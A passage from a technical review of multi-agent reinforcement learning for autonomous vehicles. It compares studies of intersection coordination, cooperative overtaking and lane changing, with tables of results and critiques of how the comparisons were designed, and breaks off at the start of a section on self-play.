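The tests used HighwayEnv, an open-source simulator with simplified vehicle motion. Lifshits and colleagues designed 18 traffic situations by hand and rotated each through four orientations, for a total of 72 configurations. In each, the three learning vehicles and the two constant-speed vehicles start at 20 metres per second, up to 75 metres from the intersection. Every configuration has at least one collision-free solution, but a simple rule such as always yielding is not enough to find one.

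The team compared MAPS with VN-MADDPG, a version of MADDPG that varies the amount of random exploration, and QMIXwD, a version of QMIX that also learns from demonstrations.

| | MAPS | VN-MADDPG | QMIXwD |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Collisions in 900 training runs** | 21 | 132 | 147 |
| **Collisions in 100 tests** | 0 | 35 | 31 |
| **Average steps to cross** | 7.8 | 12.7 | 13.2 |

The gap is large, but the comparison favours MAPS in some ways. The team wrote its own versions of the other two methods from their published descriptions. Those methods' results were still fluctuating when training ended, so they might have improved if it had continued. All three methods received the same observations, but only MAPS used a central network during the tests. The tests also reused the 72 training configurations, so at least 28 of the 100 tests were repeats.

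In a further 100 tests, all five vehicles drove with the learned policy, although MAPS had trained with only three learning vehicles. All five crossed safely in 94 tests, and the other six tests ended in collisions. The master can handle at most five vehicles because its input has room for only five.

Lifshits and colleagues tested how much the proto-plan matters by keeping the trained workers and replacing the master's output with random numbers or zeros. Over 400 tests, the average total reward was 56.6 with the real proto-plan, 25.7 with random numbers and −304.7 with four zeros. They conclude that the proto-plan is essential, but the result with random numbers suggests it matters less than that. A collision lowers the reward by at least 300 points, so a drop of 31 points is equivalent to at most about one extra collision in ten tests. The workers had apparently learned enough about these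 configurations to cross safely most of the time without useful directions. Zeros may have lowered the reward far more because the workers had rarely received such an input in training.

The proto-plans carry some information about danger. The ones the master sent when two vehicles were within 5 metres of each other clustered separately from those it sent at safer moments.

Adding vehicles gradually during training also seems to have helped. When the team trained MAPS in a single phase, it succeeded in 70% of tests with a two-number plan, 80% with four numbers, 78% with eight and 72% with sixteen. The version with no collisions had started training with a single learning vehicle.

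All these results come from one random seed, the number that fixes the chance events in training. Another seed could give a noticeably different policy, so the two-point difference between four numbers and eight means very little. The simulator also leaves out sensor errors, message delays and most of the physics of a real car, and the vehicles control only their speed.

### A roadside unit that drives the cars

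MAPS leaves the final choice to each vehicle, whereas *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning-based Cooperative Autonomous Driving in Smart Intersections* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) moves all decisions to a roadside unit. The unit monitors the intersection with laser ranging, determines whether each connected vehicle is turning left, turning right or going straight, and sends it throttle, brake and steering commands. This is much closer control than in a reservation system, which only allots each vehicle a time to cross.

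The unit has a separate policy for each of the three movements. The team trained these policies in two stages, starting with inD, a set of drone recordings of traffic at German intersections. An algorithm that learns only from recordings can overrate actions that the recordings never show, so the team used conservative Q-learning, which lowers the estimated value of such actions, and also trained the policies to imitate the recorded drivers. The recordings contain no pedal or steering data, so the team estimated the drivers' actions from changes in speed and heading.

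In the second stage, the policies were trained with MAPPO in CARLA, a detailed driving simulator. Without the recordings, policies needed far more training to reach a similar success rate.

The main tests used one CARLA intersection with five vehicles and up to three pedestrians. The roadside unit controlled one, two or three of the vehicles, and CARLA's traffic software drove the rest. In 10,000 tests, the failure rate was 0.01% with one controlled vehicle, 0.03% with two and 0.02% with three. On a second map, based on a real intersection at a Tokyo campus, the failure rate with three controlled vehicles was also 0.02%.

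Autoware, an open-source driving system, failed in 5.31% of tests at the first intersection. But it controlled only one vehicle, so this comparison is not evidence about coordination. The roadside unit's policies had also been trained in the CARLA town used for the tests, while Autoware is a general-purpose system.

### Vehicles that settle the order by message

Connected vehicles can also agree on an order among themselves. *Learning-based cooperative decision-making and control for multiple autonomous vehicles in unsignalized intersections* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2025) does this with a coordination graph that links vehicles whose paths may cross. Each vehicle first learns on its own the value of braking, holding its speed or accelerating, given the nearest vehicles in the conflicting lane. On the road, it combines these values with a score for each pair of vehicles.

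The pair score is the difference between the two vehicles' predicted distances from a target point, so actions that spread them out score higher. Suppose A is 10 metres from the point and B is 12 metres away, and in the next moment an accelerating vehicle covers 6 metres and a braking one covers 2. If A accelerates and B brakes, they will be 4 and 10 metres away, a difference of 6. The other three combinations of accelerating and braking give a difference of 2, so letting A go first gives the highest score. If both start 10 metres away, the two possible orders tie, and the vehicles need another way to choose.

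The designers wrote "nearest first" into the formula, so these vehicles do not learn a convention for who goes first. Each vehicle learns only to judge its own options.

Zhang, Xu and colleagues tested the method in numerical simulation on a crossroads and two T-junction layouts, the first of which had six vehicles. For comparison, they ran the same learned policies without the pair score.

| | Tests | Collisions with pair score | Collisions without | Average time with | Average time without |
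|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **First T-junction** | 1,000 | 0% | 22.8% | 7.4 s | 8.8 s |
| **Second T-junction** | 1,000 | 0% | 27.2% | 8.1 s | 8.9 s |
| **Crossroads** | 100 | 0% | 26% | 11.0 s | 11.9 s |

The local policies are identical, so the difference must come from the pair score and its messages. But the independent vehicles never practised against one another, and vehicles trained together from the start might have done better than they did.

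In *Cooperative Decision-Making for CAVs at Unsignalized Intersections*, Liu, Hang and colleagues (2024) derived the order of priority from attention instead. Four connected vehicles, one from each side of the intersection, each compute attention weights for nearby vehicles. Adding up these weights produces a shared ranking, in which the vehicle with the largest total gets the highest priority. The idea draws on level-k reasoning, a game theory model in which a level-1 player assumes the others do not think strategically, a level-2 player assumes they are at level 1, and so on.

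Before the vehicles act, a "safety inspector" checks their chosen actions vehicle by vehicle, in order of priority. It predicts every vehicle's path over the next five steps, and if a chosen action would lead to a conflict, it substitutes the action that leaves the fewest conflicts. This requires the connected vehicles to share their states, chosen actions and predicted paths. The inspector predicts human drivers' paths with a standard car-following formula, so its predictions could be wrong if someone drives unusually.

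The team trained the system in a custom simulator built on OpenAI's Gym toolkit, with simulated human drivers who could be aggressive, normal or timid. They compared it with plain MADDPG and with a version of MADDPG with attention but no ranking or inspector. When all the vehicles were connected, both designs with attention earned clearly more reward than plain MADDPG. In mixed traffic, the full system also outperformed the version with attention alone.

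Liu and colleagues also report better safety, efficiency and comfort, including in tests that ran the decisions on real vehicle computers. But the ranking and the inspector were always used together, so the comparison does not separate their effects. Reward also measures safety only indirectly here, because vehicles gain it for speed and for arriving, and lose it for collisions.

### Vehicles that decide alone

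In some designs, vehicles exchange no messages on the road. Guo, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Coordination for Connected and Automated Vehicles at Non-signalized Intersections*, trained eight vehicles with QMIX in SUMO, an open-source traffic simulator. Each vehicle observes only its own position, speed and identity number. It can't detect the other vehicles, so it has to learn to time its crossing to fit theirs.

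A built-in rule helps by allowing a vehicle only to brake when it comes too close to another. The traffic was also light, at 150 vehicles per hour in each lane, or one every 24 seconds, and each test lasted 20 seconds.

In testing, vehicles trained with ordinary QMIX averaged 11.3 metres per second and those trained with an improved version averaged 13.5, both without collisions. Vehicles trained with PPO, the single-agent method that MAPPO extends, averaged 10.5 and had four collisions. Guo and colleagues trained each method with three random seeds and tested the saved model with the most reward and fewest collisions. This selection favoured ordinary QMIX and PPO, whose collision counts were unstable late in training. When the team doubled the traffic and retrained vehicles with the improved version, the vehicles had four collisions.

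In the two-car crossing game, QMIX taught both cars to yield because the crash penalty was heavy. It succeeded here with a much milder penalty. The team loses 5 points for each vehicle in a collision, but earns 8 points every tenth of a second when eight vehicles drive at full speed. The vehicles therefore have little reason to stand still, and the braking rule prevents some of the collisions that such a small penalty might otherwise allow.

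*COIN* studies much denser traffic. Its main test is an intersection in MetaDrive, another open-source driving simulator. The simulation starts with 30 vehicles and adds new ones as others reach their destinations. Each vehicle controls its own steering and throttle, using only its own observations.

The cooperation comes from training, which uses two critics. One estimates a vehicle's own future reward, and the other estimates the average reward of all the vehicles on the road. Each policy update tries to increase

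Q_own + (Q_all − B),

where B is a baseline that leaves out the vehicle's own action. The baseline is meant to isolate the vehicle's contribution, as in COMA. But because B does not depend on the action, subtracting it does not change the direction in which this formula pushes the policy. Any benefit has to come indirectly, through its effect on how the critic learns.

Two other parts of the central critic matter. One learns how each vehicle affects another's next observation and reward, and the other uses attention to combine these effects across all vehicles. The researchers trained each complete method with eight random seeds and tested it 160 times. They also tested COIN without the two parts.

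| Method at the intersection | Vehicles that arrived | Vehicles that collided |
|---|---|---|
| **COIN** | 88.8% | 3.9% |
| **COIN without the two parts** | 67.6% | 22.7% |
| **CoPO**, which balances a vehicle's reward against its neighbours' | 75.2% | 16.4% |
| **ITD3**, independent learning | 72.7% | 21.8% |

A central critic did not help by itself. Without the two parts, COIN did no better than ITD3, which trains the vehicles independently using the same basic algorithm. Another method, which simply gave a central critic every vehicle's information, did slightly worse than its independent counterpart. At a roundabout that started with 40 vehicles, the full version of COIN got 90.7% of them to their destinations, and ITD3 got 81.1%.

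Without retraining, COIN coped fairly well with different amounts of traffic. Its success rate at the intersection stayed above 90% with fewer than 24 starting vehicles and fell to 84% with 36. Its vehicles sometimes move abruptly or stray from their lanes, partly because the reward does not cover comfort. The team also demonstrated COIN with eight small robots at a model intersection, but the robots followed paths that the policy had already produced in simulation.

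Zhang, Xiong and colleagues (2026), in *TSC*, instead trained each vehicle to use what it can see to estimate which vehicle should go first. In training, the simulator provides the vehicles' actual future paths. For each pair of vehicles, a formula compares how closely their paths weave together from each vehicle's point of view and gives a probability that one has priority over the other. The network learns to predict this probability. On the road, a vehicle predicts what those with priority will do and picks its response.

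TSC had fewer collisions than other multi-agent methods in four dense traffic scenarios, but it has trouble with symmetric situations. If the paths weave equally closely from both vehicles' points of view, the formula gives each vehicle a probability of one half, so the vehicles can't learn an order from the training signal.

### Does training the vehicles together help?

In *Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning-based Control in a Yield-sign Controlled Intersection*, Gujgiczer and Szabó (2026) set out to compare single-agent and multi-agent training at a HighwayEnv crossroads where one road has priority. A vehicle trained alone with deep Q-learning, among simulated human drivers, avoided a collision in 55% of tests when it made five decisions a second. It had learned to cross at top speed and leave the other drivers to avoid it. When four vehicles used this policy, only 12% of tests were free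 of collisions.

Training the four vehicles together with the same algorithm and a shared reward raised the figure from 12% to only 17%. With 100 tests for each policy, chance could easily explain this difference. The shared reward probably failed because its weights let a vehicle earn as much for driving fast in a single step as for reaching its destination.

The larger gains came after other changes.

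| Training of the four vehicles | Tests without a collision | Average number that arrived |
|---|---|---|
| **Deep Q-learning** | 17% | 2.19 |
| **PPO, fixed destinations** | 62% | 2.05 |
| **PPO, random destinations** | 40% | 2.04 |
| **Smaller reward for speed** | 48% | 2.93 |
| **Larger network as well** | 58% | 3.08 |
| **Gradual training** | 81% | 3.14 |

The 62% for PPO with fixed destinations looks better than it is because some vehicles had learned not to enter the intersection, which avoids collisions but also keeps them from arriving. Only about two of the four vehicles reached their destinations, slightly fewer than with deep Q-learning.

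The gradual training had three stages. First, one vehicle learned to cross in light traffic, and it had no collisions in testing. Four vehicles then trained together with no direct penalty for collisions, and each received half its own reward and half the group's average. After this stage, 69% of tests were free of collisions. Adding the collision penalty in the last stage raised this to 81%.

Gujgiczer and Szabó present the final result as an advantage of multi-agent training over the single-agent benchmark. But the algorithm, rewards and training schedule also changed, so their results do not establish that training vehicles together made the difference. The results are still a good reason to test a policy among copies of itself, since one that looks mediocre among accommodating drivers can be disastrous when every vehicle uses it.

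### How far the results can be compared

The main results are below, with designs that rely on a central computer first and those in which each vehicle decides alone last.

| Study | Who decides on the road | What each vehicle receives | Vehicles and simulator | Result and baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yu and colleagues | Roadside unit | Driving commands | 1 to 3 controlled vehicles out of 5, CARLA | 0.01–0.03% of tests failed; Autoware with one vehicle, 5.31% |
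| Lifshits and colleagues | Each vehicle, guided by a central network | Own position and velocity, four broadcast numbers | 3 learning vehicles and 2 at constant speed, HighwayEnv | 0 of 100 tests had a collision; VN-MADDPG 35, QMIXwD 31 |
| Zhang, Xu and colleagues | Vehicles, by exchanging messages | Neighbours' positions, speeds and messages | 6 vehicles at the first T-junction, numerical simulation | 0% of tests had a collision; same policies without the pair score, 23–27% |
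| Liu and colleagues | Vehicles, checked by a safety inspector | Nearby traffic, plus connected vehicles' actions and predicted paths | 4 connected vehicles and simulated human drivers, custom simulator | More reward than MADDPG with or without attention |
| Guo and colleagues | Each vehicle | Own position, speed and identity number | 8 controlled vehicles and simulated human drivers, SUMO | No collisions in light traffic; PPO had 4 |
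| *COIN* | Each vehicle | Own observations | 30 vehicles at the start, MetaDrive | 3.9% of vehicles collided; CoPO 16.4% |
| Gujgiczer and Szabó | Each vehicle | Positions and speeds of nearby vehicles | 4 vehicles, HighwayEnv | 81% of tests had no collision; single-agent policy in all 4 vehicles, 12% |

The last column is not a fair basis for ranking the designs, because the studies count different things. A MAPS test fails if any vehicle collides or if they do not all cross within 50 steps. COIN's percentages are shares of vehicles, and an average of 6.7 vehicles crashed, left the road or otherwise failed in its intersection runs. Most of those runs would count as failures under the MAPS definition. At the yield sign, a test can count as a success even if no vehicle crosses. The definition of a collision also varies. Guo and colleagues count one when the gap between two vehicles falls below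 0.2 metres, while Zhang, Xu and colleagues use 3 metres.

The test traffic differs just as much. QMIX had no collisions in Guo and colleagues' tests, but the version that Lifshits and colleagues built collided in 31 of 100 tests. Guo and colleagues used light traffic, a top speed of 15 metres per second and a rule that forced vehicles to brake when they came too close. In Lifshits and colleagues' tests, vehicles arrived at 20 metres per second, and two of them never slowed down. The two versions of QMIX also differed, but the difference in difficulty between the tests is probably large enough to reverse the ranking of two methods tested separately.

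Comparisons within a single study are more useful, especially when only one thing changes. The best-supported finding is that vehicles do better when their joint actions are taken into account. Adding the pair score to otherwise identical policies eliminated collisions in three layouts, although the designers wrote that score by hand. Results from eight random seeds also provide good evidence that a central critic works better when it models how vehicles affect one another. The evidence for attention is weaker because it comes mainly from reward during training.

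Two studies support gradual training, but neither completely isolates its effect. In MAPS, the single-phase and gradual versions each used only one random seed. In the yield-sign study, the rewards and the number of decisions per second changed along with the training schedule.

These studies can't establish whether a central computer coordinates vehicles better than the vehicles can by themselves. MAPS beat two methods that normally discard their central networks after training, but it also used a different learning algorithm and training schedule. A fair test would compare a central coordinator, vehicles that exchange messages and vehicles that decide alone in the same traffic, with the same amount of training and several random seeds for each.

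## How have vehicles been trained to overtake on highways together?

Vehicles at an intersection conflict at a known place, usually for a few seconds. Overtaking takes longer, can start almost anywhere on the road, and may involve different vehicles by the end. The vehicle behind must decide whether to overtake, when to pull out, which gap to use and when to move back, and the vehicles around it must decide whether to make room.

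### Overtaking on a two-lane road

Suppose a car doing 25 metres per second catches up with a lorry doing 20, on a road with one lane in each direction. To pass safely, the car must gain 60 metres on the lorry. The time and the clear road it needs are

time = distance to gain ÷ (car's speed − lorry's speed)

clear road = time × (car's speed + oncoming car's speed)

The car gains 5 metres every second, so overtaking takes 12 seconds. In that time it covers 300 metres, and so does an oncoming car doing 25 metres per second. The road must therefore be clear for 600 metres when the car pulls out.

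If the lorry slows to 18 metres per second, overtaking takes about 8.6 seconds and needs about 430 metres. The lorry ends up only 17 metres behind where it would have been, which delays it by less than a second. If the oncoming car also slows to 20 metres per second, about 390 metres is enough.

The overtaking car can also abandon the overtake. If it brakes to 15 metres per second, it drops back as fast as it was gaining, so for roughly the first 6 seconds going back is quicker than finishing the overtake. But it can only go back if the car behind has not closed the gap.

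On a one-way highway, a car that cannot finish overtaking stays in the overtaking lane longer. Most multi-agent research deals with this easier case, where vehicles compete for gaps but never meet head-on.

### Dynamic coordination graphs

On a highway, the pairs of vehicles that affect one another keep changing, so a coordination graph cannot stay fixed. Yu, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Reinforcement Learning for Cooperative Overtaking*, adapted the method to deal with this, and published a longer version as *Distributed Multiagent Coordinated Learning for Autonomous Driving in Highways* (2020). (They are a different team from the one behind the roadside unit.)

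Their simulated highway has a driving lane with a limit of 30 metres per second and an overtaking lane with a limit of 40. At every step each vehicle chooses one of the two lanes, and a car-following formula sets its speed. The reward is based on how much time a following vehicle has to react:

reaction time = (gap − shortest safe gap) ÷ follower's speed

The shortest safe gap assumes that the vehicle in front brakes at 6 metres per second squared and the follower at 4. When both are travelling at 30 metres per second, that gap is 37.5 metres, so a gap of 100 metres gives the follower about 2.1 seconds to react. A vehicle's reward is the smaller of the reaction times for the gaps ahead of it and behind it in its lane, or −5 if either gap is under 3 metres. Vehicles get no direct reward for speed and no penalty for changing lanes.

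The basic method works on a group of five, made up of one vehicle and its four nearest neighbours:

1. The algorithm links each vehicle to the nearest ones ahead and behind in both lanes.
2. For each link, a small neural network estimates the value of the four possible combinations of lanes.
3. The vehicles find the combination with the highest total value.
4. They all move, and the algorithm builds a new graph. It corrects the networks using the group's total reward and the best value available on the new graph.

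The third step uses variable elimination. A vehicle with two neighbours calculates the highest value it could contribute for each of the four combinations of their lanes, passes on those four numbers and drops out. The others do the same in turn. The last vehicle picks its best lane, and the rest then choose theirs in reverse order. This always finds the best joint action for the current estimates.

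When vehicles change places, it is difficult to decide whether each network should stay with the same vehicles or the same position. In the identity-based version, each network is assigned to a particular pair of vehicles, so if A overtakes B and they are still neighbours, the same network covers them. In the position-based version, the links form a loop that runs forward along one lane and back along the other, and each network is assigned to a position in the loop, whichever vehicles are there.

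With five vehicles, both versions earned much more reward than vehicles that learned independently, followed a set of expert rules or used MOBIL, a standard lane-changing formula. The position-based vehicles drove faster and closer together and overtook more often, while the identity-based ones kept larger gaps and overtook only occasionally.

For larger numbers, Yu and colleagues divided the traffic into overlapping groups of five. A vehicle in two groups can then receive conflicting choices. One solution lets the group in front decide first. Another compares how much value each group would lose by giving way, and follows the group that would lose more. These are the results with ten vehicles:

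| Method | Average speed (m/s) | Lane changes | Smallest gap (m) |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Independent learning** | 31.4 | 1.9 | 8.8 |
| **Expert rules** | 29.2 | 1.0 | 111.7 |
| **MOBIL** | 28.7 | 31.9 | 21.6 |
| **Front group first, by identity** | 34.3 | 22.4 | 7.4 |
| **Front group first, by position** | 32.9 | 56.2 | 16.5 |
| **Compare losses, by identity** | 33.6 | 1.3 | 11.8 |
| **Compare losses, by position** | 35.4 | 1.1 | 15.5 |

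How the groups resolved conflicts affected both their speed and how often they changed lanes. Comparing losses gave the highest speed with about one lane change, while letting the front group decide first led to as many as 56. The evidence on safety is weaker, because the team calls the coordinated policies safer based on their higher reward and gives no collision rates. The expert rules also kept a far larger minimum gap. The tests included no human drivers, since every vehicle learned and cooperated.

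Troullinos, Chalkiadakis and colleagues later combined coordination graphs with artificial force fields around vehicles on a highway without lanes (*Collaborative Multiagent Decision Making for Lane-Free Autonomous Driving*, 2021). The vehicles kept close to their desired speeds even in heavy traffic.

### Lane changing among human drivers

Zhou, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning for Cooperative Lane Changing of Connected and Autonomous Vehicles*, put automated vehicles among simulated human drivers on a 520-metre, one-way road with two lanes. Light traffic had one to three of each, medium traffic two to four, and heavy traffic four to six.

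MA2C (multi-agent advantage actor-critic) trains one network for all the automated vehicles. A vehicle loses 200 points for a collision and 1 point for each lane change or instance of harsh acceleration or braking. It earns 1 point a step for driving at top speed, and a further term rewards keeping a safe distance from the vehicle ahead. Each vehicle receives the average of its own reward and those of its close neighbours. This worked better than averaging over all the automated vehicles, and the advantage grew as their number increased.

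In one test, a vehicle slowed to let another move in ahead of it, then sped up once the lane change was complete. The reward has no term for making room, but because the vehicles share an average reward, a vehicle can raise its own reward by helping another.

The overall comparison is less favourable than the team's conclusion that MA2C consistently did best. The table gives the average reward per run.

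| Method | Light traffic | Medium traffic | Heavy traffic |
|---|---|---|---|
| **MA2C** | 58.0 | 44.7 | 32.6 |
| **Multi-agent deep Q-learning** | 47.5 | 51.6 | 48.5 |
| **MAPPO** | 32.0 | 19.3 | 5.1 |
| **MAACKTR**, another actor-critic method | 8.8 | 3.8 | 4.9 |

MA2C had the highest rewards only in light traffic. Deep Q-learning did better in the other two settings, although its rewards varied two to three times as much. Zhou and colleagues regard that variation as a possible safety problem, but they don't report collision rates, which would show whether it is one. They also trained with only two random seeds.

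### Choosing lane changes jointly

In MA2C, each vehicle makes its own final choice. *Mix Q-learning for Lane Changing* (Bi, He and Sun, 2024) adds a joint decision while the vehicles are driving. Each vehicle first ranks its own actions. If its situation is urgent, it takes its top-ranked action at once. Otherwise it proposes several good actions, and a global network picks the best combination across vehicles. Five vehicles with five actions each have 3,125 joint actions, but if each proposes only two, there are 32 to compare.

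A vehicle's urgency score is the sum of the average speed around it, the traffic density and twice the variance in speed. The reward includes a penalty for crashing, a bonus for driving fast and a smaller bonus for keeping to the right.

The tests used a one-way, six-lane highway. In the densest traffic, five learning vehicles drove among 30 others, some of them aggressive. When the learning vehicles decided jointly, runs lasted 28.8 seconds on average out of a possible 40, at 25.1 metres per second. With QCOMBO, which trains similar individual and global networks but has each vehicle decide alone, runs lasted 25.8 seconds at 22.4 metres per second. With two learning vehicles and eight others, joint decisions had no clear benefit over independent learning.

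Because a collision ends a run early, an average run of 28.8 seconds means that at least 28% of the dense runs ended in a collision. The method performed better than the methods it was compared with, but it was still far from safe.

The joint decision helped only when vehicles could sometimes override it. In medium traffic, with three learning vehicles, the full method averaged 35.1 seconds. This fell to 26.8 when every vehicle decided alone, and to 21.0 when the global network decided everything. Bi and colleagues think full central control pushed some vehicles into risky moves to benefit the group. The global network may also have done worse because it was harder to train, since it had 125 joint actions to evaluate and learned more slowly than the individual networks.

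Their vehicles also use a neural network to predict where their neighbours will be. Without these predictions, runs averaged 29.7 seconds. Zhang, Chang and colleagues had earlier added predicted paths to a lane-changing method that takes right of way into account. They used polynomial curves, which Bi and colleagues criticise because they often fail to reflect what a driver intends to do.

### Formations and changing numbers of vehicles

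Two vehicles travelling together must also choose whether to overtake as a pair, which takes longer. If the second car follows 30 metres behind the first, it must gain 90 metres on the lorry instead of 60. If it is travelling 5 metres per second faster than the lorry, that adds 6 seconds.

Chen, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning-Based Decision Making for Twin-Vehicles Cooperative Driving*, trained two vehicles to balance keeping formation with overtaking. The vehicles stay in formation in light traffic and overtake separately in heavy traffic. The method also limits a common error in Q-learning, which tends to overestimate the value of its options because it picks the highest of several uncertain estimates. When two vehicles learn a joint value, one vehicle's overestimate can spread to the other.

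A fixed pair is an unusually simple case, because on most highways vehicles constantly join and leave the group. Standard QMIX cannot handle these changes, since its networks are built for a set number of vehicles. *Multi-agent DRL-based Lane Change Decision Model for Cooperative Platooning in Mixed Traffic* (2026) avoids this problem by representing the surrounding traffic on a grid that stays the same size however many vehicles are on it. *A DRL-based Multiagent Cooperative Control Framework for CAV Networks* (2020) instead uses a graph neural network to combine what the vehicles sense, which also works for any number of them.

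### Finding cooperative manoeuvres during training

Vehicles that explore at random rarely find manoeuvres that require several of them to act together, so they often learn just to stay in lane. *Topology Enhanced MARL for Multi-Agent Cooperative Decision-Making of CAVs* (Han, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) adds two bonuses to a method based on QMIX. One rewards arrangements of vehicles that have seldom come up before, and falls from 1 the first time an arrangement occurs to 0.1 the hundredth time. The other rewards arrangements in which the vehicles' plans strongly affect one another.

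The team tested the method on a three-lane road in SUMO, with 400, 600 or 700 vehicles per hour in each lane. Between 25% and 100% of the vehicles were automated. Averaged over all 12 combinations of these settings and five random seeds, vehicles completed their task 98.4% of the time, compared with 84.4% for the same design without the bonuses. They were also slightly faster, at 17.4 metres per second compared with 16.9.

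This is good evidence that the bonuses help, because the comparison changes little else. The effect on safety is harder to judge. The collision figure fell from 1.66 to 1.18, but the team labels it per thousand in one place and per cent in another. One rival method had a lower figure, 0.54, but completed its task only 80% of the time.

### Crossing paths at a weaving area

In a weaving area, vehicles joining the highway cross paths with vehicles leaving it. *Decentralized Cooperative Lane Changing at Freeway Weaving Areas* (Hou and Graf, 2021) simulated a 500-metre stretch with three lanes. Half of the vehicles on the highway needed to leave, and all of those on the entrance ramp needed to join.

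All the vehicles were automated and used the same policy, trained with PPO, which controlled acceleration and lane choice. Each vehicle had data on the speed, indicator status and destination of up to six neighbours. The reward favoured speed and penalised short gaps, emergency braking, lane changes and attempts to move into an occupied space.

Another reward term was meant to encourage early lane changes. At each step, a vehicle receives 1 − *x* if it is in the lane it needs and −*x* if it is in any other, where *x* is the fraction of the weaving area it has already covered. The difference is always 1 point, so a vehicle that changes lanes earlier collects that extra point for more steps.

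Hou and Graf trained the policy at 1,200 vehicles per hour per lane, then compared it with simulated human drivers at three levels of traffic, with 30 runs at each level.

| Change from human drivers | 900 vehicles/h per lane | 1,200 | 1,500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Vehicles getting through** | −1.3% | +6.2% | +14.5% |
| **Travel time** | +13.7% | −29.0% | −42.0% |
| **Stops per vehicle** | −39.3% | −97.0% | −91.5% |

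The gains are large in congested traffic, but journeys took longer in light traffic. Hou and Graf suggest that the vehicles had learned to drive cautiously in congestion and kept doing so when it was unnecessary. Some of the benefit may come from knowing neighbouring vehicles' destinations, which a simpler rule could also use. The study doesn't show whether the vehicles would avoid collisions on their own, because SUMO's built-in collision prevention stayed on throughout.

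### How joint overtaking goes wrong

Two vehicles can enter the same gap because each detects that it is free, but each move makes sense only if the other vehicle stays where it is. When Bi and colleagues removed the joint decision, two learning vehicles stuck behind slower traffic both moved right. One ended up in the other's way, and the blocked vehicle swerved back left and hit a third. In another run, both again moved right, the first ran into the back of a slower vehicle, and the second ran into the first.

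Vehicles can also block the road without colliding. *A Universal Cooperative Decision-Making Framework for Connected Autonomous Vehicles* (2024) starts one of its examples with two vehicles side by side at the same speed, filling both lanes. A faster vehicle behind can pass only if one of them moves over. That study uses a planner to calculate the manoeuvre, but the same situation is a problem for learned policies because of how rewards work.

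Suppose the blocking vehicle loses 1 point once when it moves over, and the vehicle behind then earns an extra 0.5 points per step. A vehicle trained only on its own reward will never move over. If three neighbours share the average of their rewards, as in MA2C, each loses a third of a point and gains a sixth of a point per step, so the gain makes up for the loss in two steps.

Repeated lane changes are the third common failure. Two cars in one lane may both detect more room in the other and move across together, which empties their original lane and can prompt them to move back. The 56 lane changes in Yu and colleagues' ten-vehicle test suggest this oscillation. In Han and colleagues' tests, vehicles trained with a method that rewards them for behaving differently from one another changed lanes every 3.6 seconds, averaged only 5.5 metres per second and had by far the most collisions.

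A penalty for changing lanes reduces the oscillation but also discourages useful overtaking. With a penalty of 1 point per lane change, a vehicle loses 2 points by pulling out and moving back. If the higher speed adds 0.5 points per step, it must last more than four steps for overtaking to be worthwhile.

### Overtaking with oncoming traffic

Driving on a one-way road doesn't test whether a policy can tell if an oncoming vehicle leaves enough time to overtake, or when to abandon the manoeuvre. Overtaking on a two-way road also requires a much longer view. The vehicles in Yu and colleagues' study see 160 metres ahead and those in Hou and Graf's 200, but the opening example needs 600 metres of clear road. Yu and colleagues put the usual range of vehicle radio at 400 to 500 metres, so even a message from the oncoming car might arrive too late, unless the lorry slows down and reduces the clear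 road needed to about 430 metres.

In *CoopReflect*, Cui, Tang and colleagues (2025) studied vehicles that overtake a stationary lorry by using the oncoming lane. Large language models drive the vehicles in the CARLA simulator and send one another messages in English. In one version of the task, the overtaking vehicle must negotiate with an oncoming one.

After a failure caused by poor cooperation, the vehicles discuss what happened and agree on a strategy, which becomes part of their written instructions for later runs. Training does not change the language models themselves. The vehicles practised for up to 60 runs, and the team then tested them in 90 runs spread over three random seeds.

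| Training for the negotiated overtake | Vehicles that collided | Vehicles that succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| **None, with messages** | 87.8% | 11.7% |
| **Each vehicle reflects alone, no messages** | 32.8% | 36.7% |
| **Each vehicle reflects alone, with messages** | 55.6% | 43.3% |
| **Joint discussion, with messages** | 3.3% | 95.6% |

The vehicles that neither collided nor succeeded ran out of time, which happened to about 30% of those that reflected alone without messages. Sending messages did not help much until the vehicles worked out together what to say and how to respond, which brought a large improvement. But in a later set of tests, the collision rate for joint discussion was 10%, so the 3.3% figure may be somewhat too low.

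In another version, the lorry blocks the overtaking vehicle's view but can report what it sees. Joint discussion reduced the collision rate in this version from 91.1% to 1.1%.

These vehicles needed about 10 seconds of computing for each half-second of driving. Cui and colleagues then trained a much smaller language model to imitate them. It took 0.14 seconds to make each decision in the negotiated overtake, and the collision rate was again 10%.

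A stationary lorry is easier to pass than a moving one. A car travelling at 10 metres per second gains 60 metres on it in 6 seconds, half the time taken in the opening example. However, a stationary lorry cannot shorten the pass by slowing down.

Experiments on a real road have so far involved a single learning vehicle. *Learning Based High-Level Decision Making for Abortable Overtaking in Autonomous Vehicles* (2022) describes a shuttle that gave up overtaking when it detected an oncoming car and completed the manoeuvre once the lane was clear. The shuttle decided when to turn back, but it had not learned to coordinate with the oncoming driver.

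*A Self-Evolving Default Action for Cooperative Tasks with Continuous Action Space* (2026) trains two to seven vehicles to steer around one or two oncoming vehicles while staying close together, rather than to pass slower traffic. *Risk-Aware Decision-Making for Autonomous Overtaking* (2026) again uses a one-way highway, with four lanes and only one learning vehicle. None of these studies trains a moving lorry to slow down so that the car behind can pass before oncoming traffic arrives.

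## What do vehicles learn by driving among copies of themselves?

In self-play, a policy trains in traffic made up of current or earlier copies of itself. Hou and Graf's weaving area is an example, since every vehicle in it used the policy being trained. Other researchers have simulated far more driving and used copies that differ in their destinations and driving styles.

At first the copies drive almost at random. As the policy improves, the traffic around it improves too, so merges and crossings become more demanding without anyone designing them. The policy needs no examples of human driving. A vehicle learns to yield because it loses points for collisions, but it also learns to assert itself, since always yielding may mean it never reaches its destination.

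Self-play has produced superhuman players of chess and Go, where one side's gain is the other's loss. Vehicles mostly need to coordinate with one another, and many different conventions would work. Cornelisse, Hunt and colleagues (2026), in *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data*, point out that self-play can settle on a convention that no human uses. A vehicle rewarded only for reaching its destination safely might learn to drive there in reverse or on the wrong side of the road.

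### Merging among past policies

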